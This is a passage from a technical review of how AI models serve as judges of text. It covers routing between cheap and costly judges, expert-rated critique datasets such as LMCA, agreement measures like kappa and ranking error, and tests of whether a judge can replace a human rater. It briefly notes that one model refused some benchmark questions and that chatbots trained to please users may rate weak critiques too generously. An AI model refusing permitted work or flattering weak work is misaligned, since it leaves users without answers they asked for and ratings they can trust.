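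Often the texts to be judged already exist, as when someone rates critiques that people have written. The rater then uses computation only for judging, and can't skip rationales to generate more candidates instead. The rater has to decide whether rationales improve accuracy on each text enough to justify the extra computation.

### Writing less

Several designs from 2026 reduce the computation needed for generative judging by generating less text. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, studied a judge with 2 billion parameters that lists the unsupported claims in a coding assistant's report. The judge's first real choice is between an empty list and a first error, so its verdict can be read before it describes any error. Stopping there saved about 85% of the computing time, and F1, which combines precision and recall, was 83.43 compared with 83.41 for the full output.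 A judge that reasons before reaching a verdict would lose that reasoning if it stopped so early.

Other judges write a rationale only for some inputs. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) writes a chain of thought only when it is uncertain enough to need one. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.2% on RM-Bench, lower than the much smaller GRAM-R², although the two were trained differently. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a discriminative and a generative mode in one backbone. When the judge switches to writing, it can reuse the computation it has already done on the text.

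### Sending only the hard cases to a costly judge

A user can also run a judge that needs little compute on every case, and send a case to a separate judge that needs more only when the first verdict has low confidence. If the first judge uses c units of compute per case, the second uses k, and a share e of the cases goes to the second, the average compute per case is c + ek.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter discriminative judge and sent the pairs of answers it was uncertain about to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their uncertainty measure reflects how far a pair lies from the small judge's training data. They didn't send pairs just because the choice between the answers was close, since people may disagree about those and a stronger judge wouldn't settle the matter. On RM-Bench, the small judge alone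 scored 68.0% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 44% of pairs gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number chosen at random. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge than the random ones (3,007 seconds in total against 2,615), so counting calls alone overstates the benefit.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that uses much stronger models. It compares JEV, a commercial discriminative judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict, with GPT-6, which could reason briefly before answering. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 cost $12.18. JEV did well when the verdict was evident from the text, but badly when it had to work the verdict out. Both judges scored 92.5% on ordinary preferences from RewardBench, but on JudgeBench's harder questions JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. The gap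 was widest on logic puzzles, where JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%.

Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6's. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination scored 93.4%, slightly above the 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. GPT-6 judged only 31.5% of the pairs, but these were harder and cost more than average to judge. The saving was smaller in a live test on 570 harder pairs, where JEV alone scored 76.1%. The combination matched GPT-6's 90.2% on these pairs but cost 75.5% as much. The cost figures are prices, not measurements of computation, and JEV's size isn't public.

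The user has to set the threshold on labelled examples of the same kind of task, and about 100 seem to be enough if the rule for choosing it is cautious. In simulations, one rule chose the threshold that used the least computation among those with a measured accuracy loss of at most two points. The loss on new pairs then exceeded two points 40–50% of the time. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced that to about 5%.

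Routing fails if the low-compute judge's confidence doesn't indicate when it is wrong. Li and colleagues tested JEV and two generative models on spotting false claims in general prose without any reference text. All three agreed with human labels only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, yet their confidence was high. JEV's confidence carried no information about which verdicts were right. A weak judge can also defer too often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a first judge close to chance will defer on 90–100% of cases, which eliminates the compute saving.

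For routing to improve accuracy, the second judge must also be right where the first is wrong. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that a second judge could correct much less when the task was to score texts such as essays and chatbot replies against a rubric. Three cheaper generative judges repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Routing from JEV to these judges mostly saved money. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

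A second opinion can add little when judging essays by language learners. JEV matched the human raters' level 13.4% of the time, and the three generative judges matched it 14.1% to 29.8% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, a second discriminative judge, matched it 47.1% of the time, close to the 51.4% rate at which individual raters matched the average of the others. The Decider had been fine-tuned on a large set of labelled decisions, while the generative judges had only a prompt, so its lead over them may come from training rather than from being discriminative.

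## Expert ratings as the standard for testing a judge

Human raters of essays often disagree, and law examiners can disagree even more. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks fell within one point of the answer's mean.

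Arguments on open questions have no known answer to check against, so researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with ratings from experts in the field. If the judge and an expert differ, either may be wrong, or they may have read the text differently. A judge's agreement with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other.

### What the experts rate

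The dataset that includes the Aunt Dahlia argument is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Its position texts come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. People wrote some of the critiques and models wrote others. To find difficult critiques, Cooper and colleagues had their best judges rate a large batch of model-written ones and picked from those on which they disagreed most.

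Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows the ratings that Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument:

| Dimension | What the expert rates | Weak critique | Better critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
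| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing (lower is better) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
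| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Both critiques get full marks for centrality because both attack a premise the argument needs, but only the better one refutes its target.

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that a critique refutes. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Showing that X is false would lower the chance of Z to 50%, a cut of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The rater then adjusts this product for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall rating.

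Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or strong but marginal. Suppose someone objects that approval voting fails a criterion that turns out not to matter much. The objection is weak if it was meant to show that approval voting is bad, but strong if it was only meant to show that approval voting fails the criterion. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the product of each rater's centrality and strength ratings, and ignore differences in how raters divide it between the two.

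The scoring guide also contains conventions that a reasonable person might not share. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", gets a strength of 0. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique gets a very low score. A judge without the guide may differ from the expert ratings on these points without having reasoned badly.

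The dataset has two versions whose figures are easy to mix up. The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The version that Cooper and colleagues released in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

### How closely the experts agreed

To find out how reliable the ratings are, Cooper and colleagues had several people rate the same 52 critiques, spread over 19 positions, without seeing each other's ratings. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing and revising their ratings, and did some of this in writing as well. They were told to change a rating because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

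The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted sum:

distance = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Here Δ is the difference between the two ratings on a dimension. If the expert rates the clarity of a critique below 0.5, only overall and clarity count, with half the weight each. For example, Claude Opus 4's rating of the weak Aunt Dahlia critique differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 in the product and 1.0 in correctness, so the distance is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

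Before the discussion, the raters' average distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards it ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model judge at the time, was 0.169 away. The raters' figures from after the discussion somewhat understate their disagreement, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. With four raters, someone whose rating is 0.08 from the mean of the other three is only 0.06 from the mean of all four. The blind first ratings are better evidence of how closely experts agree before they confer.

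The large initial disagreements came mostly from different readings of a position or critique, and from different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. When raters disagreed on correctness, they had often estimated by eye how much of a critique was true and misjudged it. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that most of the benefit came from looking again.

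Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. In one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This supports the dataset's underlying assumption that people can judge an argument without agreeing on the answer.

Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

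Raters also disagreed about a critique that relied on an intuition. The position was that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and another's government removes their legs at birth, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.

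The last disagreement was about what the position had already taken into account. A text proposed ethnic quotas for every residential district, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave the critique 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. Anyone who proposes such quotas presumably knows about this objection and thinks that equality matters more.

Disagreements like these limit how high any judge can score. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that even a judge giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 on the August 2026 version. Epoch AI explains that the score is 100 times the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, so a score of 85 means a correlation of 0.85.

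In a textbook model of measurement error, each rating is the critique's true quality plus random noise. The highest correlation a judge can reach with the ratings is then the square root of the share of their variance that comes from quality. A ceiling of 0.85 would mean that about 72% of the variance comes from quality and 28% from noise.

The ceiling is approximate because it rests largely on about 50 critiques. A judge trained on one person's ratings could also exceed it without being better than a perfect judge. Besides learning what makes a critique good, it can learn that person's habits, which also raises its score.

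### One main rater and recognisable authors

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version. She supplied about two thirds of all the ratings, and the totals imply that more than half of the critiques have no second rating. Her occasional slips should largely average out over so many critiques, but her general outlook won't. If she requires more detail than other experts do before counting a position as refuted, a judge that applies the same standard will score higher.

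The 2025 data provide some evidence that her ratings are not merely idiosyncratic. Cooper and colleagues compared her first ratings with those of three other raters, on the 103 to 209 critiques that each had also rated. The other raters' average distances from her were between 0.139 and 0.159, while GPT-5's distance on the same critiques was between 0.204 and 0.211. But these raters were colleagues on the project or people close to it, and the researchers acknowledge that a different choice of raters might have given different results.

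The other main weakness is that a critique's quality correlates with who wrote it. Model-written critiques, about half of the 2025 dataset, are disproportionately weak. The long critiques that the researchers wrote have a distinct style and are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues point out that a judge could therefore do well by recognising the author instead of following the argument. Hiding the author's identity from the raters doesn't fully solve the problem, because they could often tell when a model had written a critique.

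### What each measure of agreement leaves out

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same ratings, depending on how they compare them. Suppose an expert rates three critiques of one position 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Judge A gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Judge B halves each of the expert's ratings and gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (1 is best) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
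| Cohen's kappa with a pass mark of 0.4 (1 is best) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa with a pass mark of 0.65 (1 is best) | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error (0 is best) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weighted pairwise ranking error (0 is best) | 0.13 | 0.00 |

**Correlation** here means Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't change if a judge lowers every score by the same amount or compresses the scale, so Judge B gets a perfect 1.00 although it gives an excellent critique only 0.45. Pooling critiques of different positions can also inflate the correlation, because a judge gains by scoring critiques lower when their position attracts mostly weak ones, even if it can't rank the critiques of any one position.

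**Cohen's kappa** measures how often two raters put a text in the same category, after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. If an expert calls 90 of 100 critiques weak and a judge calls all 100 weak, they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Correcting for chance is useful, but kappa needs categories, and turning ratings into categories discards information. Judge A agrees perfectly with the expert about which critiques score at least 0.4, but agrees less than chance would predict about which score at least 0.65.

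Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, argue that correlation with human ratings isn't enough to qualify a judge. They illustrate this with a judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people do, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to factual questions, which three people had rated 0, 0.5 or 1 against reference answers. The average kappa between pairs of these raters was 0.801. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average human rating, but only 27 of these also agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

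The count of 27 depends on the definition of "about as well". Han and colleagues allowed models to fall up to one standard deviation below the human average, and they calculated that standard deviation from only three pairs of people. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 models would have qualified. Agreement was also easier on this task than in philosophy, because everyone had a reference answer.

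**Absolute error** is the average gap between the judge's rating and the expert's. It captures harshness, which correlation misses, but it can favour a judge that gets the order wrong, as it does with Judge A here. It also depends heavily on how high the judge's ratings are overall. The average overall rating in the 2025 version of LMCA was a little over 0.3, so a judge that gives every critique 0.3 can have a lower error than one that distinguishes good critiques from bad but rates them too generously.

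Another problem is that squaring the errors rewards hedging. Suppose the experts only ever give 0 or 1, and a judge picks the right one 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, though its choices are no more accurate. Its mean absolute error would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error than a constant guess of the dataset's average.

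A measure based on order avoids these problems. Cooper and colleagues use one, the **weighted pairwise ranking error**, alongside the weighted distance from their rater test, and say that they are not yet sure which measure is best. The ranking error compares every pair of critiques of the same position. If the judge orders a pair as the expert does, the pair adds nothing. If the judge reverses the order, the pair adds the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if the judge rates the two critiques equally, it adds half the difference. The total is then divided by the number of pairs. Judge A's result works out as follows:

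- 0.9 against 0.5: Judge A gives 0.6 and 0.7, which is the wrong order, so the pair adds 0.4.
- 0.9 against 0.1: Judge A gives 0.6 and 0.2, which is the right order, so the pair adds 0.
- 0.5 against 0.1: Judge A gives 0.7 and 0.2, which is the right order, so the pair adds 0.

The error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Without the weights it would be 1/3, the share of pairs in the wrong order. With the weights, reversing a pair the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds almost nothing to the error, which is sensible because the expert's preference there may be noise.

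The weights also make the errors look small. Random ratings had an error of only 0.173 on the 2025 dataset, so 0.13 is not a good result. The measure ignores whether the ratings are right in absolute terms, so Judge B gets a perfect score. It can't use positions with only one critique, and positions where all the critiques are bad add little information. Both kinds of position were common in the 2025 version.

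### Could a judge replace one of the experts?

These measures don't say how much agreement is enough. Individual experts also fall short of perfect agreement with the group, so one option is to require that the judge do about as well as they do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts:

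1. Leave out one rater. For each text, see whether the judge or the left-out rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
2. Work out the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close, and the share on which the left-out rater is.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
4. Do this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The share of raters that the judge beats is its winning rate, and it passes with a rate of at least 0.5.

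Suppose that over 100 texts the judge is at least as close on 70 and the left-out rater on 50, with 20 ties, giving shares of 0.70 and 0.50. If ε is 0.15, the judge wins if its share is significantly above 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. With enough texts, a judge could also win with a share of 0.55 against the rater's 0.65, since 0.55 is above 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as a person.

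Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But they tried six models with four kinds of prompt, which gave up to 24 chances to pass on each dataset.

Nagl and colleagues used the test on written answers to German law cases, a kind of reasoning closer to philosophical argument. These answers have to identify the relevant rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. The study used 45 answers to 15 cases, a third written by people unaided, a third by people using AI and a third by models. Five experts shared the grading, and each answer got three blind reviews on a 100-point scale.

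The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average score and a kappa of 0.60 on whether an answer should pass. Its score for a typical answer was 10.8 points from that average, while the reviewers' own scores for an answer spanned 23.9 points on average. By these measures, the judge was well within the range of human disagreement.

The alternative annotator test was harder to pass. Two of the six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed it on the answers that people wrote with or without AI. Each beat three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60. On the model-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell to 0.00, and the other judges' rates also fell.

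Both results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The rate of 0.00 on model-written answers could come partly from the small sample, because each reviewer graded only about nine of them on average and the test is hard to pass with so little data. Some of the decline is probably real, though, since GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on these answers, at 0.64. That would be a serious limitation, because most judges are used to evaluate model-written text.

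The original test was designed for cases where the same people rate every text, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's rating, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judge passes if, allowing for sampling error, disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%.

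Omar and colleagues could check the test against known labels on one set of images. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases. None of the 11 judges passed on a dataset about persuasiveness. Agreement among the people (alpha) was 0.31 there, so a judge had to keep it above about 0.24 to pass, but the best judge lowered it to 0.18.

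The allowance grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes meaningless when people barely agree. In simulations, random ratings began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Most of LMCA has too few ratings for either version of the test, since both need at least three per text. The 52 critiques from the rater test just meet the original version's minimum of 50, but the newer version often needs about 100.

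### When models agree and experts don't

Agreement among several judges can be a misleading substitute for human ratings, which are expensive. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, and all of them had the question, the official answer and the official grading rules.

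One answer reached the right conclusions on a question of company law but didn't cite the section that is decisive in the official answer. The grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answer 1. The other two considered it good and gave it 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models identified the missing section, so their scores differed from the examiners' because they gave the omission different weight.

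Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for these three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Nearly all of the gap comes from this answer and two others with the same omission. On the other 12, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners, so the overall figures alone are a misleading comparison of how reliably the two groups graded.

Of the 26 models in the wider group, 22 also gave the three contested answers average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and its scores were inconsistent (1, 5.5 and 0.5). Most of the models treat the omission alike, but that is no reason to think they treat it correctly, because the strict reading is also compatible with the rules. With three examiners and 15 answers, the study can't show how common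 such cases are, but one clear case is enough to show that agreement doesn't establish validity.

Comparing a judge with the examiners wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either. Suppose a judge gives the contested answer a 6, as Gemini did, and we apply the first step of the alternative annotator test, measuring closeness by the root mean square of the differences:

| Examiner left out | Remaining marks | Judge's distance | Left-out examiner's distance |
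|---|---|---|---|
| The one who gave 1 | 7 and 8 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| The one who gave 7 | 1 and 8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| The one who gave 8 | 1 and 7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The judge scores better than all three examiners by giving a 6, a mark that none of them gave. A compromise does well because it is never very far from any examiner's mark. But if the omission is either fatal or minor, 6 may be the one mark that no consistent reading of the rules supports.

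Choosing a judge because it agrees with a group also tends to select the majority's view. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups often passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Where the minority view matters, they suggest running the test separately within each group, or failing a judge that makes the ratings noticeably more consistent than people's own, since such a judge conceals real disagreement. Testing within groups requires at least three ratings per text from each group, but the Thai study had only one strict examiner.

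LMCA has the opposite problem. When a critique has only one rating, that rating is the standard even if most experts would reject it, and a judge that agreed with those experts would get a lower score.

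## How well each kind of judge rates arguments

The first automated judges of arguments were discriminative. In 2016 Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych released a dataset of web arguments ranked by how convincing people found them, and trained a neural network to predict which of two arguments people would prefer. Around 2020 IBM's Project Debater, which built a system to debate people, added several similar datasets. Each entry pairs a claim with an argument for or against it, and crowd workers either rated the argument or picked the better of two. Cooper and colleagues find these arguments relatively shallow because they are only a sentence or two long, and suggest that the datasets' creators may have tailored them to the weaker AI of the time.

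### Short arguments

Once language models could follow instructions, researchers could get ratings from them without any training data. The early results that Ocampo and colleagues cite are mixed. In work by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, GPT-3 and PaLM-2 assessed some aspects of argument quality well, but in a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 ranked arguments less accurately than models trained for the purpose. The 2023 study compared an untrained judge with trained ones, so it is weak evidence about whether generative or discriminative judges rate arguments better.

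Ocampo and colleagues ran a larger test with 12 open models of 7 to 104 billion parameters and 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of arguments that shared a topic, choosing the better one on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Each model judged the same pairs on the same qualities three times without writing a rationale, and its most common answer counted as its choice.

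The best model, Llama-70B with three example comparisons in its prompt, agreed with the crowd worker on 52.9% of pairs. Ocampo and colleagues report this as a kappa of 0.493 and call it moderate, but that kappa overstates the agreement. A judge that always gives the same answer should have a kappa of 0, but by the study's calculation, always answering "A" scores between 0.41 and 0.44, and answering at random scores 0.29. If we take the 35.8% agreement of random answers as the level of chance, the ordinary kappa for Llama-70B would be about 0.27. Always answering "A", which requires no reading of the arguments, agrees with the crowd worker on 46.9% of pairs, only six points below Llama-70B.

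The rankings built from these comparisons are more encouraging. A Bradley–Terry ranking based on Llama-70B's choices correlated at 0.48 with one based on people's choices, compared with 0.12 for always answering "A". However, a judge can agree with people on many pairs and still fail completely at ranking. Mistral-22B agreed with people on about 43% of pairs, but it favoured the argument shown second so strongly that its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with theirs.

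A correlation of 0.48 is hard to evaluate. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed. Llama-70B's ranking correlated much more strongly (0.82) with that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer. Noise in the crowd workers' choices could explain the difference, since it lowers a model's agreement with people but not with another model. The two models could also be ranking arguments by similar criteria that people don't use.

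Llama-70B rated all three kinds of quality almost equally well, with correlations of 0.48 for logic, 0.49 for rhetoric and 0.46 for dialectic. A judge that formed one general impression of each argument would produce this pattern, but so might one that assessed the three separately, if the crowd workers had relied on general impressions.

### Debate speeches

Longer texts with more careful human ratings give a better test. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, such as whether to exploit genetic engineering further. The speeches average about 600 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of them. Automatic systems produced the rest, some by combining human-written arguments and others with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening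 speech for its side, and the models answered the same question.

To compare models with individual people, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated their kappa. They then replaced one annotator in each pair with a model and calculated it again. Some models did about as well as people, and Qwen-72B did better. But a judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still be well short of perfect. Suppose half the variance in each annotator's ratings comes from the quality of the speech and half from noise. Two annotators would then have a correlation of 0.50, while a perfect judge, which always gave the true quality, would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

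The researchers also ranked all the speeches by each model's ratings and by the average of the 15 human ratings, then compared the two rankings. Larger models generally did better, with a marked jump at around 7 billion parameters. Exceptions included o3, a strong reasoning model that did relatively badly.

The two comparisons sometimes favoured different models. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but put the speeches in a worse order. The smaller model's scores were spread out more like people's, which raises kappa even when the order is poor. The stronger models tended to give low scores, especially to weak speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, as the annotators did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. This would matter to a user who rejects every speech below 3.

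Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for one or two sentences of justification before the score. This slightly improved agreement with people for most of the larger models. Some of the smaller models got worse, perhaps partly because they more often failed to give a score in a readable format. Each model was tested with and without the justification, so the comparison isolates its effect. But two sentences leave little room to reason, so the result may not carry over to judges that reason at length.

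The rationales were often generic. In an automatic summary of the recurring points in Llama-3.3-70B's rationales, the most common included that a speech was a coherent opening or that it provided strong arguments. More specific remarks, such as praise for a speaker's use of evidence, were rarer.

Averaging the scores of three weak judges improved agreement with people by about five points over the individual judges, but averaging the scores of stronger judges had no effect, possibly because the stronger judges make many of the same mistakes.

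The speeches also come from sources of very different quality, so a judge could get much of the order right by recognising that GPT-2 had written a speech, without following its argument. The study also includes no trained judges. Sternlicht and colleagues left out reward models because they learn only which of two texts is better and don't give ratings on a fixed scale. Reward models therefore can't be compared with individual annotators, but their rankings could still be compared within each topic, which has about eight speeches on average.

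### Philosophical and strategic arguments

The expert-rated critiques in LMCA, the dataset with the Aunt Dahlia argument, are harder to judge than crowd-rated arguments. In experiments published in 2025, Cooper and colleagues used untrained generative judges. Each model received the scoring guide and wrote an assessment before giving its ratings.

There were reasons to doubt that stronger models would be better at this. Developers train chatbots to please their users, which could make them too generous to a weak critique. Safety training could also make models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, and philosophy often requires that. In practice the ranking mostly followed general ability. The table shows some of the models, with lower numbers being better in both columns:

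| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
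| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

The ranking errors come from 856 pairs of critiques and have a margin of error of about 0.02. GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-4o is much too large for that. The weakest models were no better than random ratings at telling which of two critiques was stronger.

The two columns measure different skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques fairly well, but its ratings were further from the expert's than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which couldn't rank critiques at all. This is possible because the distance depends on how high a model's ratings are overall. The ranking error is the better guide to how well a model can choose the best of several critiques.

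Even GPT-5 seems to have ranked critiques less well than the experts, though the size of the gap is very uncertain. On the 52 critiques that several experts rated, each expert's first ratings had a ranking error between 0.007 and 0.024 against the group's final average. GPT-5's ranking error was 0.068, with a margin of error of 0.07. The experts also had an advantage, because the final average included their own revised ratings.

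Cooper and colleagues also tested "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before answering. They compared ten pairs of models. Some pairs were the same model with thinking on and off, and others were a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Changes this small are within the margin of error.

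Their best guess is that developers teach models to think mainly by using mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. They still believe that longer reasoning can help, and found that examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes. The experiment doesn't test whether writing a rationale helps, because the models wrote one both with thinking on and with it off.

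### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Judges have improved a good deal since then. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. One of them, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself.

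LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each. LMCA's ceiling is about 85, so the index's ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In the standings of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, give or take 2.1. (Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic.) Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

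The overall score is only an indirect measure of how well a model judges arguments, partly because it is raised by high scores on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Opus 5's overall score of 73.6 implies an LMCA score of at least about 56, which is what it would have needed with scores of 100 on both of the other tests. Cooper and colleagues say that the best LMCA scores were well below 85. A score of 56 means a correlation of 0.56 with the expert ratings, which can't be converted into a ranking error like those in the table above.

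General ability predicts these scores less well among the newest models. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's models on many other benchmarks, but none was its company's best on the index. Fable 5 also refused some questions, and its score includes Opus 5's answers to those questions.

Every model in the index reasoned for as long as its settings allowed. The standings show how good untrained generative judges have become but give no information about discriminative ones.

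### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests a discriminative judge on the same kind of material. Its rating is the expected value of the digits 0 to 9. Before any training, the researchers checked how much a model loses by rating critiques in one pass instead of reasoning first. These are the ranking errors:

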